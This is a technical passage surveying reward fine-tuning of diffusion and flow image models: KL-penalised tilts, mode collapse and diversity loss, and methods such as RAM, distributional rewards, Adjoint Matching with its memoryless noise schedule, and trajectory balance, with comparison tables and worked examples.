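Flow models have no noise in their steps, so they have no step probabilities. Flow-GRPO (2025) replaces the deterministic motion with a random one that has the same distribution of partial images at every time. It generates a group of images for each prompt and uses each image's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by a standard deviation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that this kind of training is slow because it has to store whole paths and its gradient estimates are very noisy.

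If the reward is a differentiable network, training can follow its slope instead. DRaFT and AlignProp, also from 2023, use

∇r(x_0) = (∂r/∂x_0) × (∂x_0/∂θ)

where θ stands for the weights and the last factor runs back through the denoising steps. This gives a direction for every pixel, where a policy gradient has one number per image. To save memory, DRaFT can keep only the last K steps, and AlignProp picks the steps at random. Neither works with a reward such as the accuracy of a text reader, which has no useful slope. They also follow the flaws of a reward model as efficiently as its merits. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the typical result as very high scores on images that look alike and have oversaturated textures.

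Likelihood-bound methods do not use paths. They replace log q(x_0) in the policy gradient with the negative of the pretraining loss on x_0, which, with suitable loss weights, is a lower bound on log q(x_0) up to a constant. In effect, this repeats pretraining on the model's own images, with each image weighted by its advantage.

RAM, which Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, is a fast method of this type. It draws an image x_0 with any sampler, scores it, and mixes it with fresh noise ε to get x_t = (1−t)x_0 + tε. Then it trains the network's velocity v_θ(x_t) towards

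v_base(x_t) + (r(x_0)/λ) × ((ε − x_0) − v_θ(x_t)).

Here ε − x_0 is the velocity that the model would learn in pretraining for this image and noise. A higher reward moves the target further towards reproducing the image. RAM can create its training examples by adding noise because the tilt changes how likely each clean image is, but not how noise corrupts a given image. One scored image therefore yields many examples. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, RAM reached Flow-GRPO's best reward in 50 times fewer training steps for composing objects, 48 times fewer for rendering text and 34 times fewer for human preference.

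RAM gains this speed by giving up some accuracy. The exact change in velocity from the base to p* is a covariance between reward and pretraining velocity, averaged over all the tilts between the base and p*. RAM uses only the covariance at p*, because the missing correction was either too noisy or too computationally demanding to estimate for images. RAM's change matches the exact one to first order when the reward is small compared with λ. Suppose the three-output model's outputs are the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. At λ = 1 and pure noise, the exact change has size 0.62, but RAM's rule evaluated at p* gives 0.73. RAM therefore does not converge to p*, unlike methods whose training objective has its optimum at exactly p*.

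*Reward Score Matching* argues that many of these methods aim at the same kind of target and differ mainly in how they estimate the guidance towards high reward and how strongly they apply it at each time step.

### When the penalty is missing or too small

Without a penalty, the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. The DRaFT paper interpreted reward hacking as a sign of deficient rewards, and tried randomly dropping parts of the reward model during training. Jena and colleagues point out that this only maximises a different reward, which also has a single best output. Models still collapsed severely when training was restricted to LoRA, a small set of added weights.

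The penalty on leaving the base can also be far too small. In the RAM runs in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) multiply the advantage by 100 and give the penalty a weight β between 1 and 6. By the first-order relation above, this aims at a tilt with λ = β/100, measured in standard deviations of the reward. At β = 2, that tilt would multiply the odds of one image over another by e^50 if its reward were one standard deviation higher. No network gets near such a target. Training stops when the reward is high enough, and the stopping point probably matters as much for fidelity as the penalty does.

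Some methods penalise distance from a recent copy of the model instead of from the original. Zhu and colleagues warn that the model can drift from the original if the copy follows it too closely. If each round tilts the previous model exactly, k rounds produce p(x) exp(k r(x)/λ), which is a tilt of the original with λ divided by k. Zhu and colleagues' method adds a second penalty for distance from the fixed pretrained model.

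Preference scores can rise while diversity falls. In a RAM run at β = 1, Passaro and colleagues found that ImageReward, a learned preference score, rose from 0.84 to 1.12 within 30 training steps, while the diversity of images for the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward is computed for each image separately, so it does not measure how similar the images for a prompt are. Bergmeister and colleagues report that RAM reaches its rewards without reward hacking or visible loss of quality, which may well be true of single images.

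Diversity also falls in language models, where log q(x) is easy to compute and the penalty is the real KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute this to the target distribution. Equal increases in reward multiply an answer's odds by equal factors, so a small λ turns small differences in reward into near-certainty about which answer is sampled. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with λ = 0.001 (*ARMOR*, 2026). If one answer scores 0.01 higher than another, that λ multiplies its odds over the other by e^10, about 22,000. A perfect optimiser would produce the same concentration, so better training algorithms cannot prevent it.

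Ties in reward cause a different problem. Many reasoning tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the tilt keeps the base model's proportions among answers with equal rewards. Suppose the base model gives one correct answer with probability 0.19, another with probability 0.01, and wrong answers otherwise. As λ approaches 0, the probabilities of the two correct answers approach 95% and 5%, and the first remains 19 times as likely as the second at every λ.

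GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, called MARA, changes the reward. It takes a good answer z that the base model finds likely, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + λ log(p(z)/p(y)).

All good answers then have equal probability under the tilt. At λ = 0.1, the rarer answer in the example gets a bonus of 0.29, and both answers end up at about 50%. In the paper's tests on language models and a molecule-design model, this raised diversity with no loss of quality. But greater variety among good answers conflicts here with fidelity to the base, since the even split lies 2.44 nats from the base and the ordinary tilt 1.61.

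Others disagree about how much blame the KL penalty deserves:

- *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every output non-zero probability if the base does, and concludes that it cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but it offers little comfort. At λ = 0.001, an answer that scores 0.1 lower has its odds cut by e^100, and nobody will ever see it.
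- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the pressure in maximising average reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. It divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up about as frequent as their rewards are large. This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' account better than it first appears, since both blame the objective and not the optimiser.
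- *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out the penalised optimum for a base made of Gaussian clusters and a reward that falls with squared distance from a chosen point. It ties the λ at which the model collapses mainly to the width of the clusters. For two equal clusters of variance 1 centred at 0 and 4, with the chosen point at 4, its formulas imply that at λ = 2 the first cluster moves to 2, halves its variance and keeps under 2% of the probability.

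### A penalty on the path

For image models, the penalty usually isn't the KL between outputs at all. DPOK, Flow-GRPO and RAM use the average squared difference between the tuned and pretrained velocities (or an equivalent prediction),

E[‖v_θ(x_t) − v_base(x_t)‖²].

This comes from the KL between whole sampling paths. If both models add Gaussian noise of variance σ² at a step, around different means, the KL for that step is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². Adding up the steps, with the right weight on each, gives the path KL. It splits exactly into two parts:

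path KL = KL(q||p) + the average KL between the two models' ways of reaching the same output.

The second part has nothing to do with the outputs. A model that produced exactly the same pictures as the base by different paths would still be penalised. The path KL is still an upper bound on the output KL and equals it at the exact tilt, so the penalty does not change the optimum. It does affect networks that fall short of the optimum, as all of them do, because it also penalises harmless changes.

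Likelihood-bound methods weaken even this guarantee. Passaro and colleagues point out that these methods set the time weights by rule of thumb and compute the penalty on images with added noise, not on states from the sampler's own paths.

The penalty also treats early and late steps alike. Jena and colleagues find that early steps determine the kind of image and late steps fill in detail, so preserving variety mostly requires limiting changes to the early steps. The right λ also varies between networks. On their scale, the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked best at 0.1 and broke down at 10, a value at which the larger SDXL produced good images. Testing each value requires a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

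Their alternative is applied after training. At each step it mixes the predictions of the base and tuned models, starting with only the base model at pure noise and ending with only the tuned one. In a user study, this gave more varied and better images than DRaFT. However, it needs both networks' predictions at most steps, which loses some of the computation that fine-tuning saved. Shrinking the LoRA weights by a constant factor adds no computation, but it again treats all steps alike.

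### Half the target for λ log 2

Even the correct KL penalty is weak against one kind of failure. Suppose p* consists of two halves with equal probability, perhaps pictures of a zebra facing left and pictures of one facing right. A sampler confined to the first half, and perfect within it, has q(x) = 2p*(x) there and zero elsewhere. Its approximation error is

KL(q||p*) = E_q[log 2] = log 2,

or 0.693 nats. By the identity for the objective, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also derives, the sampler falls only λ log 2 short of the best possible value. At λ = 0.01, losing half of everything costs 0.007 in reward. With ten equal parts, keeping only one costs λ log 10, or 0.023.

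The training signal is even weaker than one would expect from the small number. With the KL penalty included, the policy gradient weights each output by r(x) − λ log(q(x)/p(x)). For the confined sampler, this weight equals λ log Z − λ log 2 for every output it can draw. A constant weight gives an average update of zero, so training does not move the sampler on average. If the sampler still drew right-facing zebras, they would get a large bonus, but they might appear only once in a million draws.

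Despite this, the target can still be correct. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs a reward for which the penalised optimum contains two Gaussian clusters in exactly the desired proportions. But a sampler can miss one of the clusters and still score almost as well on its training objective.

*ARMOR* reports signs of this in language models, based on tracking both directions of the KL between the trained model and a reference model. Under the usual penalty, training discarded whole lines of reasoning and performance fell. KL(reference||q), which does count missing regions, rose much higher.

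One response to mode collapse is to minimise KL(p*||q), which is infinite when q misses a mode of p*. Doing this directly requires samples from p*, which are not available. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates this objective within a group of generated answers by moving the model's relative probabilities towards those under p*. This can slow a collapse, but it cannot restore a kind of answer that the model no longer produces, because no group will contain it.

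A simpler change is to penalise KL(p||q) instead of KL(q||p), so that the model has to cover the base. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also changes the target, and that the new target need not cover every mode. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that if the best strategy beats every other by at least Δ, the others together have probability at most λ(1 − p_best)/Δ, where p_best is the best strategy's probability under the base. For λ = 0.01, Δ = 0.5 and p_best = 0.2, that is 1.6%. This is far more than the ordinary penalty would leave them, which is less than 10^−20, but the best strategy still has over 98% of the probability.

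More coverage is not always desirable, either. In maths training on the small language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results from the ordinary penalty, probably because the alternative kept the answers more random than was useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning preserves old knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, because it can shift one mode towards the reward without touching the others, while supervised fine-tuning pulls probability away from old modes to cover new ones. Both observations can hold, because a model may keep its skills on other tasks while its answers to any one prompt grow more alike.

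### Penalising the output distribution directly

Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity penalty and add a second one, on the distribution of finished images. Their method, distributional functional rewards (DFR), maximises

E_q[r] − w D(q) − λ KL(q||p)

where D(q) is a convex measure of how far q has moved from the base, or of how alike its outputs are, and w is its weight. The difficulty is that D belongs to a whole distribution, while a policy gradient needs a score for each image. The solution is to ask how fast D rises when a little probability moves to x. Call that rate D′(x; q). The method then trains on the effective reward

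r(x) − w D′(x; q).

The optimum is still a tilt of the base, with the effective reward in place of r. But the effective reward depends on the optimum, so the formula cannot be evaluated in advance. Training instead approaches the optimum step by step, estimating D′ from the current model's latest images. It adds each image's estimate to that image's advantage, so it does not need to differentiate D.

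They try three versions:

- DFR-MMD rewards an image for being far from the model's other images for the same prompt and close to images from the base. It measures distance in the generator's own compressed image representation and uses eight base images per prompt.
- DFR-FD compares the mean and spread of image features with those of the base, using three pretrained image encoders. As they implement it, this measure is not convex, so the optimum may not be unique.
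- DFR-DS only rewards images for differing from one another, as judged by DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgments.

As an example of the first version, suppose the base produces pictures A and B equally often, the two are at distance 1 from each other, and the tuned model produces A 90% of the time. Picture A is on average 0.1 from the model's outputs and 0.5 from the base's, so its extra reward is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Picture B's is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. When the model matches the base, both get zero. This extra reward is a much stronger signal than λ log 2, but it still applies only to pictures the model produces, so the method has to act before the model stops producing B.

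The tests use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two rewards. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, and OCR checks whether the requested text is legible. Because reward hacking gets worse during training, the tests compare models at equal reward, using each model's first checkpoint to reach a threshold. Each checkpoint generates 64 images for each of 256 prompts. Drift is the Fréchet distance (which compares the mean and spread of image features) between these images and the base model's images for the same prompt. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for one prompt, computed with an encoder that no version trains on.

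The GenEval table also includes AWM and DiffusionNFT, which are likelihood-bound methods, and RSM, a path-based method from *Reward Score Matching*. The speed-ups for all methods except RAM and DFR come from the methods' own papers.

| Method | Speed-up over Flow-GRPO | Drift at GenEval 0.95 | Diversity at 0.95 | Drift at GenEval 0.96 | Diversity at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (GenEval 0.63) | – | – | 0.302 | – | 0.302 |
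| Flow-GRPO | 1 | 114.3 | 0.155 | – | – |
| RSM (at 0.94) | 6.25 | 132.8 | 0.142 | – | – |
| AWM | 8 | 158.9 | 0.095 | – | – |
| DiffusionNFT | 24 | 144.4 | 0.109 | – | – |
| RAM, β = 1 | 52.3 | 132.9 | 0.163 | not reached | not reached |
| RAM, β = 2 | 57.2 | 117.0 | 0.170 | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 43.9 | 113.2 | 0.184 | not reached | not reached |
| DFR-MMD, β = 2 | 41.1 | 111.2 | 0.200 | 110.8 | 0.196 |
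| DFR-FD, β = 2 | 35.7 | 111.0 | 0.199 | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| DFR-DS, β = 2 | 40.4 | 114.6 | 0.218 | 114.5 | 0.225 |

AWM and DiffusionNFT lost the most diversity. This fits the warning about moving references, since DiffusionNFT penalises distance from a recent copy of the model, as does AWM in its main experiments. However, Passaro and colleagues evaluated only one run of each method, compared with three for every RAM and DFR setting.

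The OCR table adds diversity on DrawBench, a set of general prompts that the training did not use.

| Method | Training time (RAM, β = 2 is 1) | Drift at OCR 0.96 | Diversity, OCR prompts | Diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (OCR 0.59) | – | – | 0.258 | 0.274 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 1.00 | 219.1 | 0.128 | 0.245 |
| RAM, β = 4 | 1.85 | 138.0 | 0.185 | 0.249 |
| RAM, β = 5 | 2.05 | 136.8 | 0.192 | 0.252 |
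| RAM, β = 6 (reached only 0.95) | – | 121.7 | 0.192 | 0.244 |
| DFR-MMD, β = 4 | 2.50 | 124.9 | 0.197 | 0.261 |
| DFR-FD, β = 4 | 2.70 | 121.5 | 0.213 | 0.255 |
| DFR-DS, β = 5 | 2.08 | 136.1 | 0.224 | 0.281 |

Passaro and colleagues claim up to 29% more diversity and up to 12% less drift at equal reward. The 29% corresponds to DFR-DS against RAM at GenEval 0.96 (0.225 against 0.174) and the 12% to DFR-FD against RAM at β = 4 on OCR, so the two gains come from different versions on different tasks. On OCR, DFR-DS has about the same drift as RAM at β = 5, as expected from a reward that only pushes images apart. On DrawBench it is even more diverse than the base, so its extra diversity there is not fidelity to the base distribution.

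Some of the gains are small. At GenEval 0.95, DFR-MMD beats the best RAM setting on diversity by 0.016, and the standard deviation across its three runs is 0.015. The largest gain is clearer, at 0.051 with a standard deviation of 0.022, but it recovers only about 40% of the diversity that RAM lost. DFR-DS may also have a slight advantage on this measure, because it trains on one of DreamSim's encoders and the test uses another from the same family.

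The tests show that a stronger velocity penalty cannot replace DFR. On GenEval, RAM at β = 4 never reached 0.95 on all three runs, and every run got worse after step 240. On OCR, the best reward fell to 0.950 at β = 8 and 0.923 at β = 12. DFR adds at most 9% to the time per training step, but it needs more steps than RAM at the same β to reach a given reward.

The thresholds make the drift result look more decisive than it is. The main comparison leaves out RAM at β = 6 because it missed the 0.96 threshold on OCR. At 0.95, its drift was 121.7, practically the same as DFR-FD's 121.5 at 0.96. At 0.01 less reward, the ordinary penalty therefore gives practically the same reduction in drift, but with less diversity (0.192 against 0.213).

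## Fine-tuning towards the tilted distribution

RAM converges close to p* but not exactly to it, and many of the other methods above have no fixed target. Adjoint Matching and trajectory balance are designed so that a perfectly trained network would sample exactly from p*. Their remaining error comes mostly from the starting noise, the finite number of sampling steps and the choice of training samples.

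### Bias from the starting noise

Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the distribution of an image model's starting noise. With that distribution fixed, fine-tuning with a KL penalty on the sampling path has its optimum at p* only if the starting noise carries no information about the finished output. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the noise does carry such information.

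From here on, time runs from pure noise at t = 0 to the finished output at t = 1. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times the path KL. It cannot change how often each starting noise x_0 comes up, so it solves a separate problem for each one. The solution is the usual tilt, restricted to paths that start at x_0:

q(path | x_0) = p(path | x_0) exp(r(x_1)/λ) / h_0(x_0).

Here h_0(x_0) is the look-ahead function at the start, which is the average of exp(r/λ) over the base outputs that this noise can lead to. Averaging over the starting noise gives the output distribution

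q(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/λ) × E[1/h_0(x_0), given that the base path ends at x].

The last factor would have to be the constant 1/Z to give p*. If high-reward outputs tend to come from particular initial noise, h_0 is large for that noise and the factor cancels part of the tilt. In a flow model with deterministic steps, the noise determines the output, so h_0(x_0) equals exp(r(x_1)/λ). The factor then cancels the whole tilt, and the optimal fine-tuned model is the base model.

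In the three-output model, suppose that 70% of starting noises always lead to output 1, while the rest lead to output 2 with probability 2/3 and to output 3 with probability 1/3. At λ = 1, the optimum with fixed noise is (0.7, 0.127, 0.173), and its objective value is 0.249 below the best. The two-token sampler with no look-ahead gave the same distribution because it couldn't change its first choice either.

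A Gaussian example shows how the bias depends on the correlation between the starting noise and the output. Suppose the output is a single number with base distribution N(0, 1), its reward is r(x) = x, and its correlation with the starting noise is ρ. The tilt moves the mean to 1/λ, but training with fixed noise moves it only to (1 − ρ²)/λ. The shift is therefore 25% too small when ρ = 0.5 and 81% too small when ρ = 0.9.

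One earlier remedy was to train a second model to produce tilted starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this requires an extra model and only moves the problem to the start of the sampling path.

### The memoryless schedule

Their own solution is to add so much noise during sampling that the start no longer matters. A flow model can generate with any amount of randomness σ(t) by following

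dx = [v(x, t) + (σ(t)²/2) s(x, t)] dt + σ(t) dB

where v is the learned velocity, dB is fresh Gaussian noise, and s is the score, the gradient of the log-density of partial outputs at time t. The score is easy to compute from v. Its term compensates for the added noise, so every choice of σ gives the same distribution of partial outputs at each time. The choice does affect how strongly the end of a path depends on its start.

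For the linear path, x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1, the memoryless schedule is

σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t).

Running the process backwards from a finished output x_1 shows why this σ works. The score cancels, leaving a backward drift of −x/t. By time t, this drift has scaled x_1 to t x_1, and the noise added along the way is independent of x_1. At t = 0 the x_1 term vanishes, so the start and end are independent. Therefore h_0 equals Z for every starting noise, and the optimum is p*.

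Other schedules also remove the dependence. If we multiply σ² by a positive constant c, x_1 still shrinks to zero near the start, roughly like t^c. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the schedule above lets users switch to a different sampler after training. With c = 1, the backward process is ordinary noising, which is the same for all outputs. The tuned network therefore learns the same velocity as a flow model pretrained on samples from p*, and users can sample from it without noise. With any other c, the backward process includes the base model's score, and this conversion fails.

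The schedule is infinite at t = 0, about 1.41 half-way and zero at the end. No program can add infinite noise, so the experiments used 40 steps and

σ(t) = √(2(1 − t + δ)/(t + δ)), with δ = 1/40,

which starts at about 9.1. The δ in the denominator prevents division by zero. The one in the numerator is there for speed: with almost no noise in the last steps, the tuned model can hardly leave the base there, and a little extra noise made training substantially faster. This departs from the theory on purpose. The method also depends on having many steps, and fails on generators that take very few.

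### Regressing on the reward's gradient

The memoryless schedule fixes the target, and Adjoint Matching is the algorithm that trains towards it. Exact guidance adds ((1 − t)/t) ∇log h_t(x) to the base velocity under this schedule. The algorithm estimates the gradient from sampled paths:

1. Generate outputs from the current model with the memoryless schedule and store the partial outputs x_t.
2. Compute g_1 = ∇r(x_1)/λ at each finished output.
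3. Carry this gradient back along the path with g_{t−δ} = g_t + δ J_tᵀ g_t, where J_t contains the derivatives of the base model's drift, 2v_base(x, t) − x/t, at x_t.
4. Train the network's velocity v_θ(x_t) towards v_base(x_t) + ((1 − t)/t) g_t by least squares.

The vector g_t, up to sign, is called the adjoint. It estimates how a small change in x_t would affect r/λ at the end of the path. A single path gives a noisy estimate, but least squares fits the average over paths. At the optimum, that average is exactly ∇log h_t. This holds because h_t is the base average of exp(r/λ), so differentiating it leaves a factor of exp(r/λ) inside the average. Dividing by h_t then turns the base average into an average over tilted paths, the paths that the optimal model produces.

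The full derivative also includes terms from the current model's changes to the velocity and from the penalty on those changes. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so Adjoint Matching omits them, which saves computation and can reduce noise. Until training reaches the optimum, its updates therefore differ from the true gradient of the objective. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues still prove that p* is the only stationary point of training, provided that the network can represent any velocity.

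They tested the method in 2024 on a text-to-image flow model with ImageReward as the reward. The table gives results with deterministic sampling after roughly equal training time. ClipScore measures how well images match their prompts, and HPS v2 is a preference score that the training did not use. Diversity is again the DreamSim average, here multiplied by 100. The paper multiplies the reward by a constant, so λ is the inverse of that constant.

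| Method | λ | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | no penalty | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| ReFL (follows the reward's gradient at one step) | no penalty | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| Discrete adjoint | 1/12,500 | 29.28 | 19.73 | 53.36 |
| Continuous adjoint | 1/12,500 | 29.49 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching | 1/1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
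| Adjoint Matching | 1/2,500 | 31.64 | 24.12 | 39.88 |
| Adjoint Matching | 1/12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At its smallest λ, Adjoint Matching has about the same HPS v2 score as DRaFT-1 (the difference of 0.12 is well within the standard errors) and much more diverse samples, though they are still a third less diverse than the base model's.

The table does not show that any of these models samples p*. The two older adjoint methods differentiate the penalised objective directly, so at λ = 1/12,500 they have the same optimum as Adjoint Matching. After similar training time the three methods have diversities of 53, 48 and 37, so at most one of them can be close to p*, and probably none is. With that λ, scoring 0.01 higher on ImageReward multiplies an image's odds by e^125, so when training stops probably matters a great deal, as it does for RAM. The evidence that Adjoint Matching reaches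 the right distribution is the proof and a one-dimensional example, in which the memoryless schedule recovers the tilted distribution and constant noise does not.

### Training with noise, generating without it

Most users generate images deterministically, because it takes fewer steps. With 40 steps, the noise level has a large effect on the base model's output, although in theory every noise level gives the same distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' base model had a ClipScore of 28.32 without noise and 24.15 with the memoryless schedule, so fine-tuning started from a visibly worse version of the model than the one people use. Adjoint Matching at the smallest λ reduced the gap to about one point (31.65 without noise and 30.62 with it), and the noisy sampler then scored slightly higher on HPS v2.

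Sheng, Zhao and colleagues studied this mismatch in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. They define the reward gap as the difference in average reward between the two samplers when both use the same tuned weights. In one-dimensional Gaussian examples with reward −(x − 1)², the gap shrinks to zero as the length T of the noising process grows, roughly as 1/T for one common type of diffusion model and e^(−T²/2) for another. For general models, they prove an upper bound that grows with the noise level η, where η = 0 gives deterministic sampling and η = 1 gives the standard stochastic sampler. The bound requires strong assumptions, including a limit on how steeply the network's output can change.

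They then trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DDPO at three noise levels. The last column compares the deterministic sampler's gain over the base with the stochastic sampler's.

| Training reward (base score) | η | Deterministic | Stochastic | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (0.320) | 1.0 | 0.837 | 0.918 | 86% |
| ImageReward | 1.2 | 0.915 | 1.031 | 84% |
| ImageReward | 1.5 | 0.771 | 0.907 | 77% |
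| PickScore (20.69) | 1.0 | 21.11 | 21.28 | 71% |
| PickScore | 1.2 | 21.17 | 21.33 | 75% |
| PickScore | 1.5 | 21.10 | 21.36 | 61% |

The stochastic sampler scores higher on the training reward than the deterministic one in every row, although the paper remarks that the reverse is true for DDPO. Deterministic sampling keeps most of the gain, but the shares it keeps are smallest at the highest noise level. Training with somewhat more noise than usual (η = 1.2) gave the best deterministic scores for both rewards, perhaps because it explores more widely. Sheng and colleagues measured only rewards here, so we don't know whether the two samplers also differ in fidelity to the base distribution.

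### Giving up the exact tilt

Training with the deterministic sampler removes the mismatch. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*. They acknowledge that the resulting distribution is not exactly p*, but training avoids the very large noise at the start of the memoryless schedule, and they say it converges much faster.

Any change to a path without noise makes the path KL infinite, so Guo and colleagues penalise the size of the change in velocity instead. Their optimum moves outputs towards higher reward, whereas a tilt changes how often each output appears. This difference matters when the reward is flat around an output. Without noise, a partial image leads to only one final image, and if the reward's gradient is zero there, the training target is the base velocity, however low the final image scores. Under the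 memoryless schedule, the same partial image can lead to many final images, and the target averages over all of them.

They also let the penalty be any power m of the size of the velocity change, which makes the size of the best change proportional to ‖g_t‖^(1/(m−1)). Doubling the change takes a gradient twice as large with the usual m = 2 but 32 times as large with m = 6, so m = 6 spreads the changes more evenly over the steps. Finally, they train only the last few steps, which avoids carrying the gradient back along the whole path.

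Their tests on SiT-XL/2, an image generator with 675 million weights, make it possible to separate these effects. The training reward was HPS v2.

| Version | Steps trained | HPS v2 | ImageReward | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.183 | −0.658 | – |
| Stochastic, m = 2 | all 50 | 0.279 | −0.084 | 83.8 |
| Deterministic, m = 2 | all 50 | 0.290 | 0.185 | 83.8 |
| Stochastic, m = 2 | last 10 | 0.319 | 0.491 | 47.6 |
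| Deterministic, m = 2 | last 10 | 0.316 | 0.450 | 47.3 |
| Deterministic, m = 6 | last 10 | 0.329 | 0.535 | 47.7 |

Removing the noise saves no time per update. It improves the scores when training covers all the steps, but when it covers only the last ten, the stochastic version scores slightly higher. Most of the improvement comes from truncation, which works equally well with noise. Truncation also cuts the time per update from 345 seconds to 32 on the larger generator, FLUX.2-Klein.

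On FLUX.2-Klein, they also used coverage and recall to measure how much of the base model's range the tuned model still covered. Higher is better for both.

| Method on FLUX.2-Klein | HPS v2 | Coverage | Recall | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 0.466 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 24.1 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 24.7 |
| Deterministic, last step, m = 2 | 0.413 | 0.376 | 0.129 | 32.2 |
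| Deterministic, last step, m = 4 | 0.449 | 0.204 | 0.037 | 32.2 |
| Deterministic, last step, m = 6 | 0.470 | 0.139 | 0.012 | 32.2 |
| Deterministic, all 20 steps, m = 2 | 0.382 | 0.262 | 0.106 | 345.5 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that their method preserves the base distribution much better, but the versions with the best coverage have lower reward. At similar reward, the version with m = 6 has about three times ReFL's coverage (0.139 against 0.047), though both figures are low. The comparison also did not include a stochastic version. It is therefore still unknown how much fidelity a large model loses by giving up p*.

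### Trajectory balance

Adjoint Matching needs a reward with a useful gradient, and it must be trained on paths sampled from the current model. Trajectory balance has neither restriction. It comes from work on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to build objects step by step with probabilities proportional to a given score.

The derivation starts from a property of the exact tilt. If q is the tilted path distribution, then every path that ends in x satisfies

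q(path) = p(path) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z.

Take logarithms, move everything to one side and square it:

loss(path) = [log Z_θ + log q(path) − log p(path) − r(x)/λ]².

The network learns q, and log Z_θ is one extra number learned alongside it, which avoids having to compute Z. If the loss is zero on every path, the paths follow the tilted distribution and the outputs follow p*. Given x_0, the path probabilities under q sum to one, while those on the right-hand side of the first formula sum to h_0(x_0)/Z. The loss can therefore be zero on every path only if h_0 is the same for every starting noise, as it is under the memoryless schedule.

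In the three-output model at λ = 1, suppose q is still the base and log Z_θ has its correct value, 0.684. The expressions inside the square are then 0.684, −0.316 and −1.316 for outputs 1, 2 and 3. Training therefore lowers the probability of output 1 and raises those of outputs 2 and 3, output 3 most strongly.

*Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and Scimeca, 2024) introduced this form of the loss for diffusion models and called it relative trajectory balance. "Relative" refers to the pretrained model, whose path probabilities appear in the formula. The paper proves that the loss is asymptotically correct and tests it on image generation, filling gaps in text, and control problems in which the base model imitates recorded behaviour.

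The equation must hold on each path separately, so training can use paths from any source, including old samples, draws from the base and the results of a search. A policy gradient, by contrast, is an average over the current model's own outputs and needs correction weights to use samples from elsewhere. This freedom matters most for mode collapse. For example, the sampler confined to left-facing zebras has q(x) = 2p*(x) on its half of the target. If it trains only on its own pictures, log Z_θ settles at log(Z/2) and the loss is zero on everything it draws. If we then add one right-facing zebra from another sampler, and q gives it a millionth of its probability under p*, the expression inside the square is −log 2 − log(1,000,000), or about −14.5. The loss on that picture is about 210, the largest in the training set.

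Trajectory balance can use samples from neglected regions but does not find them, so they have to come from elsewhere. It also has to store information for every step of a path. According to Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, its memory use grows in proportion to the path's length.

A language model has only one left-to-right path to each text and no starting noise. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, fine-tuned language models with GFlowNet objectives to sample from distributions whose texts the base model can score but not sample directly, such as the possible middles of a story with a fixed beginning and end. *FlowRL* (2025) also matches a reward distribution instead of maximising reward, and uses this to train language models to reason.

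For image models, *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) reintroduces the reward's gradient, so, like DRaFT, it needs a reward whose gradient is informative. *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment* (2024) is another attempt to apply this kind of training to image rewards.

### The variance of the log weights

Trajectory balance is closer to ordinary KL-penalised training than it looks. Define a path's log importance weight as

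log w = log p(path) + r(x)/λ − log q(path).

The trajectory balance loss is the square of log Z_θ − log w. For a fixed q, the constant log Z_θ that minimises the average loss is the average of log w, and the minimum is the variance of log w. This variance is zero only when all paths have the same weight, in which case q is the tilted distribution.

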